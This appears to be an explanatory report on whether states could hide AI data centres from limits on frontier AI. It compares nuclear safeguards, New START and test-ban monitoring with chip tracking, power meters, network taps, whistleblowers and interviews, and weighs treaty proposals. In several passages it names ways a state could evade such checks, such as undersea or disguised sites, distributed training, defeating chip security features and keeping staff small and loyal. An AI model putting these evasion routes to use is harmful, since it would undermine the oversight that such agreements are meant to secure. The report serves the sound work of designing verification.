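# Hidden AI data centres and the verification of limits on frontier AI

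## How nuclear weapons are monitored and how AI training differs

A hidden AI data centre is an AI computing facility whose existence, owner or purpose a state conceals from other states. Whether such concealment is possible matters to governments that agree with rivals to limit advanced AI, because they need some way of knowing that the rivals keep the agreement. Even without an agreement, governments may still fear that a secret project elsewhere will overtake their own. Some analysts expect satellites, inspectors and counts of computer chips to reveal any project big enough to matter. Others expect that a determined state could hide one anyway. A third group would rely less on finding a rival's project and more on threatening to disable it.

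Nearly everyone debating how to verify limits on AI reasons from nuclear weapons, where rival powers have more than fifty years of practice in checking on each other. Only part of that experience applies to AI.

### Chips, compute and weights

*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The core of such a model is a long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs text, images or other data through it, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training produces a file containing the weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up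 two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines without repeating the training.

Training and running a model both use compute, or computing work, which engineers count in elementary operations, or FLOP (a single multiplication of two numbers is one). AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. A data centre is the building or campus that houses them, often by the thousand, with their power supply, cooling and cabling. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a collection of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. For example, 20,000 chips that are half as fast as an H100 make 10,000 H100-equivalents.

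The compute of a training run, the computation that produces or improves a model, is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × running time in seconds

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A thousand would need roughly two and a half years to reach the same total. An agreement may set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which it forbids a training run or requires the developer to declare it. Unlike a cap on missiles, which limits the number of objects, a compute threshold applies to the total operations in a training run, so a developer with fewer chips can still reach it by running them for longer.

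### What counts as verification

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping to an agreement. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, adopts this sense from United Nations usage and warns that computer scientists use the same word for checking that a program behaves as intended.

Arms control does not require certainty that every violation will be detected. Mittelsteadt cites the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence: if the other side breaks the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should find out early enough to respond and deny it the benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American governments have called a treaty that meets this standard "effectively verifiable". Mittelsteadt argues that a system that falls short of the standard can still do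 some good, because a government that cannot be sure of escaping notice may decide not to cheat.

Much of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other collection that it uses without the other side's cooperation. The United States and Russia gathered most of their information about each other's compliance this way, and added inspections and data exchanges from the 1980s on.

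Strategists distinguish two kinds of attack that a government might consider when the evidence stays uncertain. A pre-emptive attack responds to a threat that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Bombing a half-built data centre, years before any model trained there could threaten anyone, would be preventive.

### Accounting for material inside a state

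Nuclear verification takes two main forms, and Panda and McKeon (2026) observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI often switch between them without noticing. One form checks that a single state's civil nuclear programme really is civil. The other applies between states that have agreed to restrict their weapons or tests. It has no standard design, and the parties negotiate how intrusive it will be.

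The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material inside states through safeguards, a system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections. States without nuclear weapons accept these safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the routine. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare the result with the declared accounts, check the layout of the plant and keep it under surveillance. To find undeclared plants, the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services and on its own more limited information. It then has to get access to the suspect site, which is much easier in states that have signed an Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement whose model text dates from 1997.

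To judge how much missing material should raise an alarm, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up at least 20 per cent, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further, it is an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235. These quantities allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not critical masses.

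The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, pessimistically assuming that the workshops already exist and the staff have practised with dummy parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes 7 to 10 days if it is already metal, one to three weeks if it is in pure compounds, and one to three months if it is in irradiated fuel. Low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. A Nonproliferation Policy Education Center critique of the agency's methods explains that, in principle, the time allowed for detection should roughly match this conversion time. The agency's traditional timeliness goals are one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that stole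 finished metal could in theory make the components before the next scheduled check.

Inspectors must watch for both a single large theft and "protracted diversion", in which an operator removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. The agency's list of possible concealment methods includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site during an inspection. Environmental sampling helps against some of these. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories examine the dust. Particles too small to see can reveal how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and they are hard to clean away.

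*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four new institutions, describes the IAEA's mix of information-sharing, on-site inspection and interviews as the gold standard. That is a fair description of the method, but the countries with the leading AI developers have never been subject to the full safeguards that an "IAEA for AI" would copy. Only states without nuclear weapons have a duty to accept them. The United States, Russia and China, as recognised nuclear powers, have opened only facilities of their own choosing.

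### Counting weapons

Arms control between states starts from weapons that both sides admit to having. The Soviet Union long refused to let inspectors in, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflights, seismographs and intelligence work, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By 2010, when the United States and Russia signed New START, the two sides had added many more ways to check compliance.

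New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the parties checked these limits. They kept a shared database of the weapons' numbers, types and locations, and each missile and bomber had its own identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so the United States knew when to look for it by satellite. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones.

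At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each carry a single warhead back through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover them to protect the design, as long as the number remained obvious. Heavy bombers did not normally have nuclear weapons on board, so inspectors would have found none to count. The parties instead agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, though some could carry 16 to 20. An arbitrary definition like this can work in a treaty if both sides apply it.

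The US State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update* explained that data exchanges gave a detailed picture of the forces, inspections confirmed it, and satellites and other national means of monitoring backed up both. The two governments halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia then refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that American officials saw no breakout from the limits, but in three successive annual reports could not confirm that Russia had stayed under the warhead cap. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *The Aftermath* that the US relied on satellites and intercepts to judge that Russia may have exceeded the cap by a small number during parts of 2024. This was a weak finding about a rival's nuclear arsenal, even though the US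 has one of the most capable intelligence systems in the world.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's central limits for another year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not replied by that date. President Trump called for a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. China declined to join disarmament negotiations at this stage. The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they announced no arms-control talks and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Negotiations on a successor treaty had still not begun in December,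 according to the Arms Control Today editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that the three powers will let each other's inspectors in any time soon, and any plan for foreign inspectors in American or Chinese data centres has to account for that. The federation points to a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which states would use national or commercial satellites to count launchers and bombers. Panda and McKeon argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI.

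### Listening for tests

Monitoring a ban on nuclear tests requires no access to anyone's bases, because an explosion sends waves through the ground, the sea or the air. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide sensor network to detect these waves, as it describes in *The International Monitoring System*. The full design has 170 seismic stations for shocks in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations for sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations for very low-frequency waves in the air, and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles or gases, with 16 laboratories to analyse the samples. By February 2026 the organisation had certified 307 of the 337 facilities. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

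Nuclear test monitoring also has a known detection limit. According to the CTBTO (2026), it reliably detects explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in April that the organisation is "way less confident" below that level, Rudaw reported.

A dispute over an event in 2020 shows that events below the limit can be hard to identify. On 22 June 2020, a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from the direction of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. US officials say it was a secret nuclear test, and one of them, Christopher Yeaw, saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. NDTV reports that another official accused China of muffling the blast and that China has denied the allegations.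 The CTBTO found two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tonnes, but said its data alone do not permit a confident judgement about the cause. The treaty provides for further checks, including on-site inspection, but only after it enters into force, and nine of the 44 states whose ratification it needs have yet to ratify. The dispute has remained unresolved for more than six years because nobody has had the right to inspect the site.

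### Nuclear weapons and AI, item by item

An agreement to limit AI training would combine features of these systems. It would bind rival powers, as New START did, but it would restrict something used in ordinary industry, as nuclear fuel is, and someone would have to account for it there. The AI chip is the obvious candidate for plutonium's role. Baker says the IAEA concentrates on nuclear material because obtaining it is the hardest step towards a bomb, and because it is rare and radioactive, which makes it unusually easy to track. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a partly similar case for compute. Frontier models need it, it is measurable, and unlike data and algorithms it consists of physical objects that few companies can make.

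| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, both rare and radioactive | Advanced AI chips; one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of them |
| Production plant | Enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants with specialised equipment | Large data centres, which also do other computing |
| Emissions | Radiation and particles that identify the material | Heat and electrical load, which indicate energy use but not the task |
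| Test visible from afar | Yes, above about 500 tonnes of TNT | No; developers test a model by running it indoors |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Weights copy like any file; chips do not |
| Civilian use | Nuclear power, at a limited number of licensed sites | Very wide; the same chips and often the same models serve businesses, scientists and the public |
| Amount needed for a dangerous result | Roughly fixed by physics | Falling, as better algorithms get the same result from less compute |

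The analogy is strongest in the top row. Chips can be counted, and their production is more concentrated than uranium mining ever was. But chips in a warehouse or a lorry emit nothing that would reveal them, so a count depends on paperwork and inspection, without the help of radiation detectors.

Copying and the falling compute requirement weaken the nuclear analogy most. The IAEA can keep the same 8 kg threshold for plutonium year after year because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. AI has no such constant, and Baker notes that a threshold for high-risk training would ideally change over time so that it still covers dangerous runs as algorithms become more efficient. The compute used for the largest frontier models has doubled about every six months over a decade, according to the Scientific Advisory Board, which makes the leading projects bigger and more conspicuous. But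 the compute needed to reach any given level of ability falls, so smaller and less conspicuous facilities become able to train models that match earlier frontier models.

A bomb programme that inspectors discover late still has only as many bombs as its material allows, but a trained AI model can be copied. The best time to discover a hidden training run is therefore before it ends. Afterwards, the model is a file that may already exist in several places, and closing the data centre would stop further training there without removing the model. The holders of the file would still need chips to run it on a large scale. Inspectors could look for those chips, but they would have to start a new search.

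### What a distant observer can see

The Scientific Advisory Board also lists "detectable" among the advantages of compute, on the grounds that large-scale AI development needs a great deal of physical equipment. A large data centre needs a heavy power supply and turns nearly all of that power into heat, so it also needs cooling equipment, much of which usually stands on the roof or beside the walls. These signs are hard to miss if the facility is large enough, but they show only that it uses a lot of electricity. Satellites can't show an analyst whether the chips are training a new model, running an old one for paying customers or simulating the weather, let alone what a model in training will be able to do. The popular claim that nobody could hide a big training run because satellites would see it therefore confuses detecting a building with detecting the work inside it.

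Close-range measurements are of limited help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible checks, concludes that measuring a whole data centre's power draw fails if other power-hungry computing shares the site, and therefore favours separate buildings for AI. The Scientific Advisory Board finds that even tamper-detecting meters that record the energy use of individual chips and the traffic between them cannot verify what the chips are computing. Mittelsteadt, who wrote about military machines such as drones and not about data centres, proposed reading the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics emit when they run code. The monitor would have to be attached to the machine and would be meant to detect deviations from a pattern that inspectors had already approved.

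All of these instruments need the owner's consent, so they count as inspections, not national technical means. New START had a milder version of this problem; satellites could count silos, but checking warheads required inspectors. The test ban is easier to monitor because a nuclear explosion itself produces the signal to be detected.

### Four kinds of concealment

"Hiding a data centre" can mean at least four things, and a method that works against one of them may be useless against another.

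A state might build a data centre that no outsider knows about. The nuclear counterpart is the undeclared enrichment plant, which early safeguards were poor at finding because they focused on declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of six layers of checks, suggests using satellite and aerial images, including infrared, together with inspections of suspect sites and information from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment. It concedes that these methods would struggle to find data centres that are well secured and hidden from view, such as those under water.

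A disguised data centre is visible on satellite images, but outsiders take it for something else, such as a factory or a warehouse. More images of the same roof may add little. It helps more to find evidence that conflicts with the cover story, such as a supposed warehouse with the electricity supply of a steelworks, and then to have the right to visit. Military sites are harder to check because governments will not explain why they use the power they do, and inspectors on a base could learn things that have nothing to do with AI. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping AI data centres away from military sites.

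A data centre can be known to run AI while its owner hides what the chips are doing. The owner may say that the site serves customers when some of the chips are training a model above the threshold. Nuclear safeguards were originally built for a similar situation, in which an operator might misuse a declared plant. The IAEA checks the plant's design and measures what goes in and out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies the design check to data centres, where it would guard against hidden rooms full of undeclared chips. The measurement has no ready equivalent, because a training run uses up no material that an inspector could weigh afterwards.

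Finally, a state could use distributed training, which spreads one project over many small sites that work together over a network. A dangerous project might then not need a large facility. Each site might be known, look harmless and fall below every threshold on its own. The nearest parallel is protracted diversion of nuclear material, which involves many small amounts that matter only in sum. Accountants can catch it because they know what the total should be. For chips, that would take a national inventory good enough to show that several thousand are missing, or records of what each small site computes and which other sites it exchanges data with, and satellites cannot supply either.

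## The case that large-scale AI development can be verified

Most people who believe states can verify limits on AI accept that satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. They would rely on other evidence, much of which requires the other side's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Hidden buildings and distributed training can defeat a search for sites, but all the chips pass through a narrow supply chain.

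The same survey concludes that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments are determined and the monitored country takes part. Most of the instruments it covers need years of research first. Until then, inspectors with physical access could often take their place, for example by counting the chips in a declared data centre and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there.

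### Dividing the task

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adapts a framework from the IAEA. Organisations with large numbers of AI chips would confidentially declare which chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

A declared use can break the rules in two ways. The declaration may be false, as when a developer reports training a small translation model but trained something much larger. Or it may be true but describe a forbidden activity, as when a developer openly releases a model that has not passed a required safety test. Undeclared uses can take two forms. Some of the chips in a known data centre may do work that is missing from its records, or the owner may have a data centre, or a large collection of scattered chips, that it never declared.

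If inspectors can rule out all four, no large violation is left. A state could still combine two small violations by hiding half of a forbidden project in the gaps in a known site's records and running the other half at a hidden site, so the study suggests setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Perfect records from every known data centre would achieve little if the state could easily build a hidden one.

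The framework applies only to large-scale computing, which the study defines as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months.

### Six layers of checks

The study then describes six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could cover all four kinds of violation on its own.

| Layer | How it works | What it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
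| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do, or refuse to run without permission | False or missing records; use of chips in hidden sites | Researchers have often broken such features, and a fix may mean replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy samples of the data that passes between chips | Traffic that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
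| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signals, and trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | More computing than the declarations explain | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Anything that a willing employee knows about | A few loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
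| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Stories that contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Hidden sites and projects, even without consent | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and meters are useless in a building that inspectors don't know about. To deal with hidden data centres, those two layers would have inspectors follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, or would put chips in sealed servers that stop working without permission. The study treats satellite images, financial audits and information from suppliers only as supplements, because a careful violator could evade them.

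Supporters expect the layers to reinforce each other, because evading one often exposes a state to another. To defeat a chip's security features, a state needs engineers to find a flaw or technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of them might reveal the effort. A state that puts a data centre under water to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, whose staff could alert an inspector or a foreign agency. Large AI projects also employ many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini.

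Those numbers may not last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If AI does more of the research, a covert project will have to trust fewer researchers, though it would still need people to build and maintain its data centre.

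The technical layers are also unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little preparation. An agreement that took effect soon would therefore rely heavily on these last three layers, which depend on people. A state could weaken all three at once by keeping the staff of a hidden data centre small, carefully vetted and closely watched.

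### How the chances of detection add up

A simple calculation shows why supporters put so much weight on having several methods. Suppose that five methods each have a 30 per cent chance per year of exposing a certain covert project, and that success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. (The 30 per cent is invented for the example.) The chance that all five miss the project in a given year is

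0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 83 per cent. Over two years it rises to 97 per cent. Five mediocre methods make a good one, provided they really are independent.

Now suppose that the five methods share a weakness, and that in half of all cases the project's staff is so small and loyal that none of them works. For each method still to succeed 30 per cent of the time on average, it must catch 60 per cent of the other projects. Together the five then catch 99 per cent of those (1 − 0.4^5) and none of the well-guarded ones, which gives 49 per cent overall. A second year of searching adds little, because nearly all the projects that survive the first are well guarded, and the figure stays below 50 per cent however long the search continues. In the extreme case, where all five methods catch exactly the same projects, the figure is 30 per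 cent, the same as for one method alone.

The methods must also cover the same kind of violation. If each of the five covered a different kind, a state that cheated in one way would face only one method, with a 30 per cent chance of exposure. Similarly, a regime that used chip records for known data centres and informants for hidden ones would have only one method for each. It therefore matters that each of the six layers covers all four kinds of violation.

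### How much detection is enough

Nitze's standard for nuclear treaties requires only timely warning of significant violations. Applied to AI, it might allow a few dozen undeclared chips, but not a hidden site able to train a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a similar approach. It mentions that a government might settle for 90 per cent confidence that the other side complies, and it describes power meters and similar sensors as suitable where a modest share of unexplained computing is acceptable.

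It is hard to say what counts as significant, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a particularly dangerous model, and the amount keeps falling. The study therefore argues that probably no regime could keep a given ability out of reach forever. It presents verification as a way to watch the most advanced projects, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

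Imperfect detection may also deter. Cheating fails to pay, on average, when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

At an 83 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 1.2 times the gain. At 49 per cent it has to be about twice the gain, and at 30 per cent more than three times. Possible penalties in the study range from sanctions, export controls and the loss of security guarantees to cyber or physical attacks. The other parties could also stop complying. If the evidence is ambiguous, the study proposes smaller steps, starting with a request for clarification, then closer inspections or a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips.

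This logic is most convincing for breaches that bring a limited advantage. A government that expects a secret AI project to make it the dominant power will value the gain very highly, and it may also expect to be strong enough by then to withstand the penalty. Deterring such a government requires detecting the project while it can still be stopped.

### Two designs for an agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, whose executive council would initially consist of those two countries. Scher and colleagues think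 both must take part, and eventually every other country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the two countries alone would probably gain a couple of years.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine verification, relying mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. The limits on research look harder to police than the limits on training, because a few people with little equipment may be able to come up with a better algorithm.

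The coalition's intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reports, power data, tip-offs and short-notice inspections to find existing chips. Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until tamper-resistant devices could take over some of the monitoring.

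The low limit makes sense because larger clusters can finish a training run much sooner. At 40 per cent of an H100's 10^15 operations per second, 16 chips need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand chips need 29 days. Yearly inspections would be far too slow to stop a hidden cluster of a thousand chips before it finished a forbidden run. The limit still leaves a gap, however, because 16 chips can pass the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days without anyone monitoring them.

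Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. They also concede that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. The six-layer framework only partly supports their chip limit because it was designed for thousands of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that checks on smaller amounts of computing would have to be more precise and more intrusive. Verification of the treaty could miss many groups of 20 or 30 chips and still meet Nitze's standard, as long as those groups could not work together, but it would have to find clusters of a thousand chips within weeks.

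Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, rely less on limits and more on openness. Their "Plan A", published in July, is a scenario they recommend rather than predict. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, so governments can follow developments and enforce safety rules, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The scenario also includes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Separate supplements cover verification and covert projects.

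If all AI research had to be public, inspectors could treat any secret research group as a violation, whatever it was working on, without having to prove that its model was dangerous. But a covert project could read the published research too, so it would need less talent and fewer experiments of its own. It would start close behind the public projects and could overtake them if they slowed down and it did not.

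### Who makes restraint depend on verification

By 2026 the leading AI companies were publicly discussing restraint, though they differed in how closely they tied it to verification. In June Anthropic said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to "verify that the others have actually stopped" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The American think tank IFP, which reports the letter, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

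In September Amodei proposed three steps towards a slower pace of development:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Amodei calls this the key step for making any commitment verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
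3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, both responded favourably, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The evaluators in the first step could learn a great deal about a company that lets them in, but they could not discover a secret project in another country, the problem the third step has to solve.

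The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in November and narrowed the position. It describes halting or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In its account of the third step, the United States coordinates with China on safety while keeping its export controls. It proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace at the frontier. Amodei therefore supports a verified slowdown, but not the halt that the draft treaty would impose.

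*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, dated 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and argues that without shared rules cautious companies will fall behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

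OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity comes closer than a compute threshold to measuring what a model can do, but evaluators need access to the model to calculate it. Counting chips would not reveal a secret model's perplexity, so a treaty based on perplexity would still need some way to find hidden projects.

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and the public can be confident that AI is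 a force for good. The third aim is a form of verification for developers, but the announcement does not describe how governments would check one another or make British restraint conditional on such checks. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

### Practising before there is a treaty

Governments could start developing verification methods before they agree on any limits. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between experts and draw on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

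The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it. American officials doubted that they could judge the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, partly because the rock beneath the two countries' test sites transmits shocks differently. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Besides seismographs, they used a cable buried near the bomb, and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

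In an AI version, engineers from rival countries could test power meters and network taps on a data centre running a job that both sides knew in advance. They would learn how often the instruments misidentified the work, and each side could look for ways to fool the instruments before a treaty depended on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports a modest start within one country, a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially using chip security features. The scientists of 1988 knew where and when each bomb would go off. Joint trials in declared data centres would similarly improve the instruments for known sites, but would do much less to help find hidden ones.

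## The case that verification will fall short

Inspectors, network taps and staff interviews help only if a government lets outsiders in. Sceptics doubt that rival governments will do so, and the most carefully developed version of their argument does not depend on anyone planning to cheat.

### Why honest states turn inspectors away

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should prefer an agreement that settles their disputes the way the race would have. Such agreements are rare, and the usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. A state could remove that fear by giving the other side enough access to its territory, but in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman think the trouble is what else the inspectors would learn. An inspection that shows that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

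Their model has an arming state, which could secretly build new weapons, and a watching state. If the watching state catches the other cheating, it withdraws the benefits of the agreement and may respond with an arms build-up or war. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the arming state has no reason to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where

- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period
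- τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- S is what the two states together save by having an agreement, which is also the largest possible reward for compliance
- G is the gain from having the new weapons, compared with getting caught
- k is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, either because the weapons appear or because monitoring finds the attempt. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest sufficient level of monitoring the transparency requirement. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, monitoring has to catch 33 per cent of attempts in each period. Doubling the prize G to 100 raises that to 89 per cent, and doubling the chance of quick success instead raises it to 88 per cent. Both changes are plausible for AI, because governments may expect an enormous prize and better algorithms keep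 shortening the work.

Access also has an upper limit. Let E(τ) be what the watching state could get by attacking or arming with the help of what it has learned, and R what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming openly. If T is the total value that the two share under the agreement, the agreement can last only if

E(τ) + R ≤ T

E(τ) must be low enough that some division of the benefits leaves both sides better off than breaking the agreement. More access raises E(τ), so this security requirement sets a maximum for τ, while the transparency requirement sets a minimum. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If a state's own satellites and spies already provide the minimum, inspections are unnecessary and the problem does not arise.

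One result is encouraging for engineers. If inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, there would be no ceiling. The two states could always find an agreement, however tempting the prize, even if monitoring were imperfect.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly, and both make the model too optimistic. The first is that monitoring never produces false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, and evidence about data centres is ambiguous enough to produce many. The second is that everyone learns immediately when an attempt to arm succeeds, because a newly armed state will want to use its strength in bargaining. But a government with a powerful secret AI system might prefer to keep it hidden and use it to build a better one.

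Coe and Vaynman chose their historical cases for variety, not at random, but the arms races involved account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch. They reached no such agreement on aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so checking would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

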